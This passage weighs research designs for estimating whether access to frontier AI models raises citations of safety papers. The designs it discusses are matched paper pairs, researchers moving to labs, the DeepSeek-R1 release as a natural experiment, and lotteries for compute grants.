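One approach is to compare matched pairs of papers, where one used a frontier model and the other did not. The papers in each pair would cover the same narrow topic, come from the same quarter, and have similar author records, team sizes and numbers of models. The average difference in citations within pairs would estimate the effect of access, provided that the papers do not also differ in some unrecorded way, such as the quality of the idea.

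If citations vary as widely as in the data of Hao and colleagues, such a study would need about 380 pairs for an 80% chance of detecting a 44% difference, and about 105 pairs for the same chance of detecting a doubling. Close matching might halve those numbers by removing some of the variation. The 409 papers with citation counts in *Does progress in AI safety require progress in AI?* could make at most 204 pairs, and far fewer good matches. A larger collection, such as the 2,328 safety papers from three machine learning conferences, would be a better place to start.

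Another design compares researchers' papers from before and after they join a frontier lab. This removes fixed differences between people, such as talent. Since careers also develop with time, the study would need a comparison group of similar researchers who stayed at universities. Suppose papers by researchers who moved rose from the 60th to the 75th citation percentile, while papers by those who stayed rose from the 60th to the 68th. The estimated effect of the move would be 15 − 8 = 7 points.

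A researcher who joins a lab gains its publicity, colleagues and money along with access to its models, and any of these could explain a rise in citations. Labs may also hire people whose work was about to attract more citations anyway. To isolate the effect of the models, one could compare papers written at the lab using internal models with those using only open-weight ones. If both groups gained equally, the models would be an unlikely cause. One could also track researchers who leave a lab, since they lose internal access but keep their reputation.

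The release of an open-weight model can expand researchers' access without their changing jobs. When DeepSeek-R1 came out in early 2025, outside researchers could retrain and inspect a model close to the frontier if they had about nine 80-gigabyte GPUs to hold it. A study could compare citations before and after the release for groups that had enough hardware and groups that had the typical four GPUs. If access raises citations, the better-equipped groups' citations should rise relative to the others' after the release, mainly in areas such as interpretability that need a model's parameters. Theory papers should show no such change, so they would be a useful control.

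Releasing a model also makes it a more popular research topic, though. Many people wrote about DeepSeek-R1, and papers on it would have gained citations even if the model had taught researchers nothing new. DeepSeek also released smaller models trained on R1's outputs, which ran on modest hardware and narrowed the difference between the two groups. Repeating the comparison over several releases would help, because the releases differ in popularity and hardware needs.

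Random assignment would give the most convincing evidence of whether access to larger models leads to more citations. Programmes that give researchers computing time or API credits often have more good applicants than they can support. If a programme chose among qualified applicants by lottery, winners and losers would otherwise differ only by chance, so comparing their citation ranks two or three years later would estimate the effect of the extra access. This would not cover unreleased models or versions saved during training unless a frontier lab agreed to include them in the lottery.
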